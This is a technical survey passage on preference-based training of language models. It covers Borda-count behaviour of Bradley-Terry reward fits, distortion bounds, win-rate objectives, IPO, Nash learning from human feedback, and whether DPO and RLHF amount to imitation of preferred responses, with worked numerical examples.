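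### Borda count

With more than two responses, there is an exact description of how the fit orders them. The Borda score of a response is the probability that it beats a randomly drawn competitor:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \succ z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that also covers competitors drawn with unequal probabilities, provided that both members of a pair come independently from the same distribution. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in the reward of $y$ cannot lower the loss any further, which requires that

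$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The fitted reward thus reproduces each response's average win rate, but not its result against each competitor. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. In the cycle with unequal frequencies, the Borda scores are 0.550 for C, 0.533 for A and 0.417 for B, the same order as the fitted rewards. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cautions that Borda scores determine only the order of the rewards, not their size.

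The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win, so it can choose a different winner from majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red comes first because it wins seven pairwise votes to blue's six, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability. A policy trained on a reward that follows the Borda count moves towards answers that few people strongly dislike, and critics of the rule say these answers tend to be bland.

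Training can also hurt a minority with much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

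Borda scores also depend on which responses are in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model can phrase one answer in many ways, and each paraphrase counts as another competitor. In the cycle, A's share of 0.6 could consist of six paraphrases of one answer, and C would rank first because of them. Many developers also replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. This leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the two-group example, using the majority verdict would turn a 52.7% preference for X into a unanimous one, and the fitted gap would grow without limit.

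Siththaranjan and colleagues measured one effect of hidden context on a public dataset, HH-RLHF. Labellers judged half of its response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them is not given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness pairs scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both halves. The researchers then trained a model to output a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that rate differently on the two criteria. The best version of this method cut the rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points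 lower than that of the standard model trained on both halves.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility pooling can cost. They define the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each labeller's log odds equal the utility gap times a constant $k$. (This $k$ is separate from the drift weight beta.)

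The two-group example fits this framework with $k$ at 5. X's supporters value it at 0.6, Y's supporters value it at 1, and both groups value the other response at 0. Without a drift penalty, RLHF always gives X, for an average utility of 0.33. Always giving Y would achieve 0.45, so the ratio is 1.36. Worse populations exist. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each labeller supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

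$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is 2.53 when $k$ is 5. RLHF without a drift limit can do worse than this, but never worse than the square of the same expression, 6.42.

A limit on drift can make the worst-case distortion far larger, so that it grows exponentially in $k$. In the proof, nearly every comparison involves one response, $c$, which the reference model almost never gives. The fit therefore ranks the other two responses, $a$ and $b$, by how they do against $c$, and gets their order wrong. The drift limit keeps the policy away from $c$, so it has to choose between $a$ and $b$ using this incorrect ranking.

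That construction depends on comparing answers that differ greatly from the reference model's own. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. When the comparisons come from the reference model and the size of rewards is capped, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $k$. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The running example has no mismatch because its pairs come from the reference model. Developers who build pairs from other models' answers, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, lack this guarantee.

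### How well fitted rewards predict choices

Few people who use the Bradley–Terry model believe it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. On this view, a reward model should be judged by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, by whether its probabilities are accurate, and by the behaviour it leads to.

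When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard reward model on helpfulness pairs alone, it agreed with labellers on 72.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. When they added harmlessness pairs to the training data, it agreed on 68.2%. No reward could reach 100%, so these figures are better than they look. In the three-response example, even the true rewards predict only 76.4% of choices between different responses. If labellers agree with one another as often as those of Ouyang and colleagues did, a perfect predictor would match at most about 84% of individual choices. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that a simple reward captured much of what was predictable and missed a noticeable part.

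Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the data that affect accuracy. The margin is the reward gap between two responses, and a larger margin means that a moderate error in the scores will not reverse their order. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine rewards for the responses that matter in use:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q\,[f-g]}$$

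In this formula, $f$ and $g$ are any two candidate rewards, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the rewards $f$ gives the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree on the pairs in the data, and the denominator measures how much they disagree on responses from the test distribution $Q$, prompt by prompt. If labellers never saw C, two rewards could agree on every comparison and differ only on C, which would make $\lambda$ zero.

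To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear scoring layer on features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every version on prompts and responses from one of them, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
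| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety and have the lowest connectivity to the general-purpose test set, which helps explain their lower accuracy. The two measures do not fully explain accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF is lower than HH-RLHF on both but slightly more accurate. The test labels came from another reward model, whose scores cannot produce cyclic preferences. The accuracies therefore show how well the method recovers an existing score and are weaker evidence about human choices.

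Good predictions are evidence that the Bradley–Terry model summarises pooled choices well, but they do not rule out the failures described above. In the cycle with unequal frequencies, the fitted reward predicts 63.0% of choices correctly, close to the best possible 66.7%, even though it ranks B and C in the wrong order. In the two-group example, no predictor without access to the labeller's identity could predict choices better than the fitted reward, which still favours the response with the lower mean utility.

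According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted order matches mean utility if, broadly, hidden context adds independent noise to each response's utility, with the same distribution for every response. Random misjudgments by labellers may come close to this. The Pell Grant example does not meet the condition, because information about the grant varies in value between students far more than most other content does. The researchers are also wary of the opposite error, giving full weight to the intensity of preferences, which would let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate.

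## Win rate as the objective

A reward fitted to comparisons reproduces each response's average win rate, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate should be the starting point. They prove that any evaluation that respects the comparison data is a form of win rate, and they classify training methods by whether they maximise a win rate.

### The theorem and its conditions

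Zhang and Ranganath ask how to turn comparison data into a score for a policy, and they impose two conditions:

- Preference-consistency: if labellers prefer one response to a given competitor more often than they prefer another response to that competitor, the response they prefer more often must score higher against it.
- Prevalence-consistency: prompts, competitors and the policy's own responses must count in proportion to how often they occur.

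Prevalence-consistency makes the score an average. Preference-consistency makes each term in the average an increasing function of the preference probability. The result is

$$W_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the distribution of competing responses and $h$ is any increasing function. With $h(p)=p$, this is the ordinary win rate, the probability that a labeller prefers the policy's response to the competitor's.

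In the three-response example, suppose the competitor is a sample from the reference model. A, B and C then win with probability 0.393, 0.616 and 0.798, where a response wins half the time against itself. The reference model has a win rate of 0.5, and the RLHF optimum at beta 1 has a win rate of about 0.616. A policy that always gives B would have almost exactly the same win rate as the RLHF optimum.

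### Reasons to reject a condition

Under preference-consistency, a response's score depends on how often people choose it, not on how much the choice matters to them. In the example of two groups of labellers, X wins 52.7% of the pooled choices, so it must score above Y, although Y has higher mean utility. Someone who wants to maximise mean utility should reject the condition, but will then need more information than ordinary comparisons provide. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al.) tries to recover preference strength from response times and annotator agreement, which are noisy signals. The theorem also applies the same $h$ to every prompt, so a 60% preference between two jokes counts as much as a 60% preference between two pieces of medical advice.

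Prevalence-consistency is the more debatable condition for safety, because an average can hide rare failures. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on 99 prompts out of 100 and 0.1% of the time on the last one, while another wins 59% of the time on every prompt. The first has a slightly higher win rate, 59.4%, but many developers would choose the second. Setting $h$ to the log odds can address some of this concern, because log odds fall steeply as the win probability approaches zero. The average is then 0.332 for the first model and 0.364 for the second. Another option is to replace plain averaging, as in the risk-sensitive games that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proposes for robust preference learning.

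Averaging also does not reward variety. A mixture of responses scores the average of what its parts would score alone, so no mixture can beat always giving the best response, which is C in the example. A developer who wants varied answers must get them from something other than the win rate. RLHF gets them from the drift penalty, which depends on how the policy spreads its probability and not on what labellers prefer.

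The theorem shows that anyone who wants an average score from comparisons alone can choose only the function $h$ and the opponent $q$. Those choices can change which policy scores highest. The theorem does not establish that win rate is the right measure of a good model.

### RLHF and the Psi-PO family

RLHF corresponds to a particular choice of $h$, the logit function $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns a probability into log odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of a preference equal the reward gap, so

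$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{p(y\succ y')}{1-p(y\succ y')}\Big] = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\big[r(y')\big]$$

The last term is the opponent's average reward, which the policy cannot affect. Maximising average reward is therefore the same as maximising the average log odds of winning. In the example at beta 1, the RLHF optimum has an average reward of 1.064 and the reference model has 0.5, so the optimum's average log odds of beating the reference model are 0.564.

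The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes RLHF as optimising a reward score rather than the probability of winning against other policies. The identity above narrows that contrast, but it assumes Bradley–Terry. When no reward fits the comparisons exactly, the fitted reward and the average log odds can differ. In the cycle with unequal frequencies, the difference is small, with C leading B by 0.54 in fitted reward and 0.55 in average log odds.

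Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already built a family of objectives on this idea. They write $\Psi$ (psi) for the increasing function and add the usual drift penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim q}\Big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\Big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

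This family of objectives is called Psi-PO, for Psi-preference optimisation. Its optimum has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the average of $\Psi$ in place of the reward. If $\Psi$ is the logit function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF objective, the DPO loss and Psi-PO all have the same optimal policy.

Azar and colleagues think the logit is a risky choice because it puts a high value on small increases in preferences that are already strong. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log odds, about as much as an increase from 0.50 to 0.67. At a preference of 1 the log odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never gives the losing response, however large beta is. A finite dataset can show a preference of 1 by chance. If labellers prefer one response to another 80% of the time and three of them judge the pair, all three will choose the more popular response about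 half the time. The estimated preference is then 1 instead of 0.8, and the drift penalty cannot counteract the error.

Their alternative is the identity function, $\Psi(p)=p$, which makes the objective the ordinary win rate minus a drift penalty. They call this version identity preference optimisation (IPO) and derive a loss that trains on the comparisons directly. Since two average win rates can differ by at most 1, the policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the logit version produces C more than 99.9% of the time. The identity version produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.066, 0.305 and 0.629, for a win rate of 0.716.

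The choice of function matters even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. A policy that gives C 52% of the time and A 48% of the time has a slightly higher average reward than one that always gives B (1.04 against 1), but a lower win rate against the reference model (0.603 against 0.616). RLHF without a penalty would therefore favour the mixture of C and A, while maximising the ordinary win rate would favour B.

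*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 2.197 and 0.693. Without restrictions, always giving the highest-reward response is best for both average reward and win rate. The two measures disagree if the policy must give the lowest-reward response twice as often as the highest. Mixing those two responses in that ratio then yields the highest average reward, 0.732, but always giving the response with reward 0.693 beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. A strong drift penalty can act like such a constraint, so the disagreement can arise in ordinary training.

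### An opponent that adapts

The choice of opponent can also reverse a ranking. A policy that always gives B beats the reference model more often than the mixture of A and C does, but the mixture beats B in 50.9% of direct comparisons. The problem is more serious with cyclic preferences. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Munos and colleagues show that such a cycle can arise even when every labeller is consistent, for example if one person ranks the responses C, A, B, another B, C, A, and a third A, B, C.

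In the running example, a policy that always gives C wins 55% of the time against the reference model, the highest rate available. But it loses two times out of three to a policy that always gives B. That policy loses to one that always gives A, which in turn loses to the policy that always gives C. Training repeatedly against the latest winner would therefore cycle through these three policies.

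Munos and colleagues therefore choose the policy that does best against its own worst opponent:

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;p(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $p(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the win rate of one policy against the other. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. The method is called Nash learning from human feedback. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and wins half the time against any policy. When Bradley–Terry holds, as in the running example, the equilibrium policy always gives C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the solution is also called the von Neumann winner, and credits an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues with first considering this form of the problem.

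The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. Unlike a fitted reward, a preference model with enough data and capacity can match every preference in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), regardless of how often each pair appears.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a diverse population better. They imagine three almost equally common types of people whose pooled preferences over three responses form a cycle. A small change in the proportions makes one response's fitted reward slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises reward gives only that response. The equilibrium policy still gives all three about equally often. This contrast is strongest without a drift penalty, because with one, nearly equal rewards would leave the RLHF policy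 close to the reference model, which might itself be varied.

In practice, Nash learning also limits drift from the reference model. Munos and colleagues subtract a penalty for each player's divergence from that model and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response to a prompt from the current policy and another from an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The preference model compares the two responses, and its output is the reward for the policy's response. Munos and colleagues also prove that, for an unrestricted policy, the divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

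Researchers tried several training opponents on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 Large judging the results. The policy trained against a blend containing a small share of the reference model beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, while a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference model did so 14.8% of the time. Even against the reference model, its training opponent, the second policy had the lowest win rate of any trained policy, at 94.3%, compared with 99.0% for RLHF. The penalty and the differences between the judge and the models used in training complicate the comparison, and the researchers caution that they did not set out to show that one method is better. Still, training a policy to maximise a win rate evidently does not guarantee a high one.

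### Why a lower loss can mean fewer wins

Zhang and Ranganath define two guarantees for a training objective. Win-rate correspondence means that any improvement in the objective is an improvement in some form of win rate. Win-rate consistency means that the policy that is best for the objective also has the highest win rate of that form. An objective that is itself a win rate has both by definition. With a drift penalty, the guarantees apply to the win rate minus the penalty, so training can improve the objective while lowering the win rate if drift falls enough.

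DPO and fine-tuning on preferred responses do not maximise a win rate, and Zhang and Ranganath prove that they lack the guarantees of methods that do. The distribution of preferred responses in the data limits the win rate that fine-tuning can reach. When DPO's premises hold, its target is the RLHF optimum, so perfectly trained DPO and RLHF models have the same win rate. Before training reaches that optimum, a lower DPO loss may come with a lower win rate.

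The table shows this for the running example, with beta at 1 and unlimited comparisons drawn from the reference model. The loss is averaged over pairs of different responses, and penalised reward is the RLHF objective.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
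| B-heavy policy | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.683 |
| C-heavy policy | 0.34, 0.23, 0.43 | 0.574 | 0.618 | 0.717 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.534 | 0.616 | 0.767 |
| C nearly always | C above 0.999 | 2.62 | 0.798 | −0.301 |

The policy that nearly always gives C has the highest win rate and the worst loss, which is unsurprising because it drifts so far. But drift cannot explain why the B-heavy policy has a lower loss than the C-heavy policy while winning less often, because the B-heavy policy also earns less penalised reward, which already accounts for drift. A developer who used the DPO loss to choose between these two policies would pick the one that does worse on the objective RLHF maximises.

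The DPO loss weights each error by how often the pair appears in the comparisons. The win rate depends instead on how often the policy itself gives each response, and moving probability to C raises it most. The B-heavy policy has raised B and C by the same factor, so its implicit rewards predict that labellers choose C over B half the time, when they do so 73% of the time. But only 11% of informative pairs compare B with C, so this error adds little to the loss. The C-heavy policy underestimates how often labellers choose B over A, and that error gets more weight because 67% of informative pairs compare A with B.

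The mismatch could matter whenever good responses are rare in the data. It does not prove that DPO usually fails this way, because ordinary training might not reach either policy.

### Win rates after real training

Zhang and Ranganath compared RLHF, DPO and fine-tuning on preferred responses using the open language model Pythia-2.8B and conversations from OpenAssistant and Anthropic's HH dataset. They used a model as an oracle judge, with its preferences replacing those of the labellers. Because the judge's preferences are known, one can calculate from theory how often the RLHF optimum should win.

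After RLHF fell short of its predicted win rate, the researchers looked for what distinguished the more successful runs. Training loss predicted the win rate, with a p-value of 0.0000827 (the probability of an association at least this strong if none existed). Beta did not (p = 0.133), and neither did the choice of preference estimate used in training (p = 0.968). In theory, beta should matter a great deal. In the running example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the optimum's win rate from 0.616 to 0.720. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of optimisation limited the policies' win rates more than the choice of target did.

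The link between training loss and win rate is partly built in, because the loss of a win-rate objective is a penalised win rate with its sign reversed. It is more informative that changing the target made no detectable difference, though the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. With 100 test prompts, a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the gap between the B-heavy and C-heavy policies in the table would be too small to detect. The judge was only 68.8% accurate, which matters little for whether training reached the judge's optimum but more for whether people would like the results. The experiment is good evidence that poor optimisation can outweigh the choice of objective in a small model. It cannot establish how much beta matters in general, or whether larger models have the same difficulty.

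*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a more recent comparison, found no stable ranking of methods. It reports win rates on HH prompts for Qwen and Gemma models against each family's original instruction-tuned model. Training started either from that model or from a version with further supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Starting point | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original model | 79.0% | 50.1% |
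| DPO | Original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward optimisation | Original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO | Fine-tuned model | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward optimisation | Fine-tuned model | 73.8% | 75.9% |

When training started from the fine-tuned model, DPO had a higher win rate than direct reward optimisation for Qwen but a lower one for Gemma. The choice of starting point changed DPO's win rate on Qwen by 35 points, far more than many differences between methods. A theory that considers only what each method targets would not predict which does better in a given comparison, because the outcome also depends on the model, the data and how well training works.

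The percentages also leave out ties. When DPO started from the original Gemma model, 507 of the 800 comparisons were ties, so its win rate of 47.1% comes from the other 293. For Qwen with DPO after fine-tuning, counting each tie as half a win would lower the win rate from 82.0% to 77.1%. A trained model with a higher win rate against the original model also does not necessarily beat another trained model directly, as the mixture of A and C showed in the running example.

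## Imitation of preferred responses

Fine-tuning on preferred responses discards the rejected ones and trains the model to reproduce the rest. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF and DPO are also forms of imitation learning, though less obviously. In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. In their account, the responses that labellers preferred are the demonstrations, and the reward model is an intermediate step towards reproducing them. This claim concerns the target distribution, so it can be tested on the three-response example.

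### From preferred responses to the RLHF objective

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ for the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues begin with a policy of this form:

$$\pi_\phi(y) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r_\phi(y)\big), \qquad Z_\phi = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r_\phi(y)\big)$$

This is an energy-based model, which gives every response a score and rescales the results into probabilities. It has the form of the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$, but $r_\phi$ can be any function at this stage, so the form excludes only responses that the reference model never gives.

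The next step fits $\pi_\phi$ to the preferred responses by minimising the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$, as supervised fine-tuning does. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}}\Big[-r_\phi(y_w) + \log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r_\phi(y)\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the scores of preferred responses, and the second penalises high scores in general. The sum is the normaliser again, which nobody can compute for a real language model, so Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model inside it with a distribution that gives half its probability to the preferred response in the pair and half to the rejected one. Only two terms remain, and the bracket becomes

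$$-r_\phi(y_w) + \log\Big(\tfrac12 e^{r_\phi(y_w)} + \tfrac12 e^{r_\phi(y_l)}\Big) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w)-r_\phi(y_l)\big) - \log 2$$

Without the constant, this is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model.

The last step accounts for the reinforcement learning. Sampling from an energy-based model takes a lot of computation, so Xiao and colleagues distil it into an ordinary language model by minimising the reverse KL from the policy to $\pi_\phi$. This gives the RLHF objective. They claim the correspondence is exact when beta is 1, with $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ all equal at the optimum.

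The forward KL fit and the distillation step are both sound, so the argument depends on whether the two responses in a pair can stand in for the reference model.

### Testing the claim on the example

Xiao and colleagues do not calculate $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$, and the test that follows is not in their paper. If the two responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, then

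$$\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}(y) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$$

where $w(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the reference model. The factor of 2 arises because $y$ can be either member of the pair. Zhang and Ranganath give the same distribution without the constant. The rejected responses follow the same formula with $1-w(y)$ in place of $w(y)$.

| Response | Reference model | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | RLHF optimum at beta 1 |
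|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.729 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0.231 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.343 |

The RLHF optimum gives C more than twice as often as C appears among the preferred responses. Even the untrained reference model imitates those responses better. The KL divergence from the preferred responses to the reference model is 0.037, compared with 0.116 to the RLHF optimum.

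The rewards also differ. Exact imitation at beta 1 requires each reward to equal $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, which makes the reward for B 0.45 higher than for A, and the reward for C 0.26 higher than for B. Both true gaps are 1, and the Bradley–Terry loss recovers them. Changing beta cannot remove the mismatch, because RLHF divides every reward gap by the same beta, so equal gaps stay equal.

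The formula also limits how much imitation can raise a response's probability. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so no response or group of responses can be more than twice as common among the preferred responses as it was under the reference model. If a model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, refusals make up at most 2% of the preferred responses, even if labellers prefer a refusal every time. RLHF has no such limit, and at a beta of 0.1 it raises the probability of C almost tenfold.

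The test includes pairs of identical responses. These make up 46% of draws in the example but are very rare when a real model writes long answers. Without them, the preferred response is A with probability 0.206, B with probability 0.517 and C with probability 0.277, so C's probability has more than doubled. This distribution still does not match the RLHF optimum, since the implied reward gaps are 1.61 and 0.47.

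In practice beta is usually far below 1. Xiao and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. If a reward model did learn the gaps of 0.45 and 0.26, RLHF with a beta of 0.1 would give C 81% of the time, about five times its share of the preferred responses.

### Why the pair cannot replace the reference model

The replacement would be harmless if the rejected response were an independent sample from the reference model. The fitted reward would then be the log ratio of preferred to reference probabilities, as imitation requires. Xiao and colleagues use this fact in a separate derivation of the DPO loss, where they assume that rejected responses come from the reference model.

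But labellers reject a response because they like the other one better, so rejected responses are worse on average than the reference model's output. In the example, C makes up 10% of the reference model's responses and only 4% of the rejected ones. Training therefore uses a sharper contrast than the one between preferred responses and ordinary ones. If the preferred and rejected responses were paired at random, with the frequencies in the table unchanged, the fitted reward gaps would be 0.91 and 0.90, most of the way from the imitation gaps to the true ones. The remaining difference comes from how labellers' choices link the two responses in a pair.

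At the start of training, however, the imitation account is exactly right. While the policy still equals the reference model, the expected DPO gradient is beta times the gradient of fine-tuning on preferred responses. This is because the preferred and rejected responses together are samples from the reference model, and the gradient of a model's log probability averages to zero over its own samples. Lowering the probability of the rejected responses therefore has the same average effect as raising that of the preferred ones. The two methods diverge later. Fine-tuning stops when the policy gives C 16% of the time, whereas DPO at beta 1 continues to 34%.

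In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the DPO loss in a similar way. They also fit a model by maximum likelihood and use the rejected response to estimate the sum over all responses. However, they treat the preferred response as a sample from the RLHF optimum. This does not match the example either, because C appears among labellers' preferred responses less than half as often as it does in samples from that optimum.

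Their derivation is more useful as a guide to choosing rejected responses. The estimate of the sum improves when it includes responses that the current model rates highly. Their method, MC-PO, therefore samples the rejected response from several candidates, favouring those with a higher implicit reward. Such a response is a hard negative, one that the policy barely distinguishes from the preferred response, and it produces a larger gradient. They report that MC-PO beats existing methods on common alignment benchmarks. They also prove that their estimate of the sum's gradient is unbiased if the response in the preferred position comes from the model being fitted, a condition that an ordinary dataset of labelled pairs does not meet.

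### An expert that fits the comparisons

A weaker version of the imitation claim holds for a different expert. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a list of candidate responses, one written by an expert and the others drawn independently from the reference model. The task is to identify the expert's response. If the expert is the RLHF optimum at beta 1, the probability that a given candidate is the expert's is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

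In the example, the expert writes C and the reference model writes B with probability $0.343 \times 0.3 = 0.103$. The reverse happens with probability $0.379 \times 0.1 = 0.038$. The expert therefore wrote C in 73.1% of the pairs containing B and C, which is exactly how often labellers prefer C to B. The same holds for the other pairs. Labelled data contain the pairs in different proportions, but this does not affect the target of an unrestricted policy.

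DPO at beta 1 can therefore count as imitation of an expert whose responses are distributed like the RLHF optimum. But no such expert wrote any of the data. The expert's distribution is defined through the reward and the reference model, so predicting its responses requires knowing the reward first. This version of the claim is equivalent to the usual account of RLHF and adds no separate prediction about the result of training.

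Chen, He and their co-authors also derive a loss for responses with numerical rewards, and show that for two responses it becomes the DPO loss as a temperature setting goes to zero. In that limit the better response is always labelled as preferred, as it would be by labellers who never make mistakes. The limit isn't needed if labellers are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, because their choices then average out to the labels that the loss uses at a temperature of 1.

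### How much fine-tuning on preferred responses can gain

If a developer does fine-tune on preferred responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ is the actual target. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model which reaches it has a win rate against the reference model of

$$W = 0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(w(y)\big)\Big]$$

For a single prompt, the win rate is the sum of $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)^2$ over all responses, which is twice the average of $w(y)^2$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The average of $w(y)$ is 0.5, so the average of $w(y)^2$ is 0.25 plus the variance of $w(y)$.

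In the example, the variance is 0.0198. The win rate is 0.540, compared with 0.616 for the RLHF optimum at beta 1. If labellers liked all of a model's responses equally, the variance would be zero and fine-tuning on the preferred ones would not raise the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath suggest collecting comparisons on more varied responses, so that some are clearly better than others.

The win rate cannot exceed 2/3. The average square of $w(y)$ is the probability that one response beats two others drawn independently. At most one of any three responses can beat both others, so this probability is at most 1/3, and the win rate is twice this probability. A model reaches the limit if it has very many different responses and labellers rank them without error or ties. Imitating preferred responses is then the same as best-of-2 sampling, which draws two responses from the reference model and returns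 the better one.

Zhang and Ranganath extend the theorem to other rules for selecting training data. The gain in win rate is larger when a rule keeps few responses and its choices closely follow labellers' average preferences. In the three-response example, dropping pairs of identical responses raises the win rate of fine-tuning from 0.540 to 0.620, slightly above the RLHF optimum's at beta 1. This filter would have almost no effect with a real model, but keeping only the best of many responses would make a difference.

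In the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuning won about as often as the theorem predicts, but RLHF did not. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the better a method is in theory, the harder it is to optimise, with RLHF at one extreme and fine-tuning at the other.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking fits

RLHF usually produces better models than fine-tuning, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the two have the same target. They explain that reaching this target would take complete data and unlimited computation. When a policy falls short, where it ends up depends on the direction of the KL divergence. On their account, fine-tuning minimises a forward KL and covers everything in the data, while RLHF minimises a reverse KL and concentrates on high-reward responses.

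To see how the two directions differ, suppose the target gives each of two good responses 49% of the time and each of two bad ones 1% of the time. Suppose also that the policy can only give all four responses equally often, or give one good response 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| All four responses equally often | 0.60 | 1.27 |
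| One good response 97% of the time | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favours the evenly spread policy because the concentrated policy almost never gives the second good response, but the evenly spread policy gives a bad response half the time. Reverse KL favours the concentrated policy because it rarely gives a bad response.

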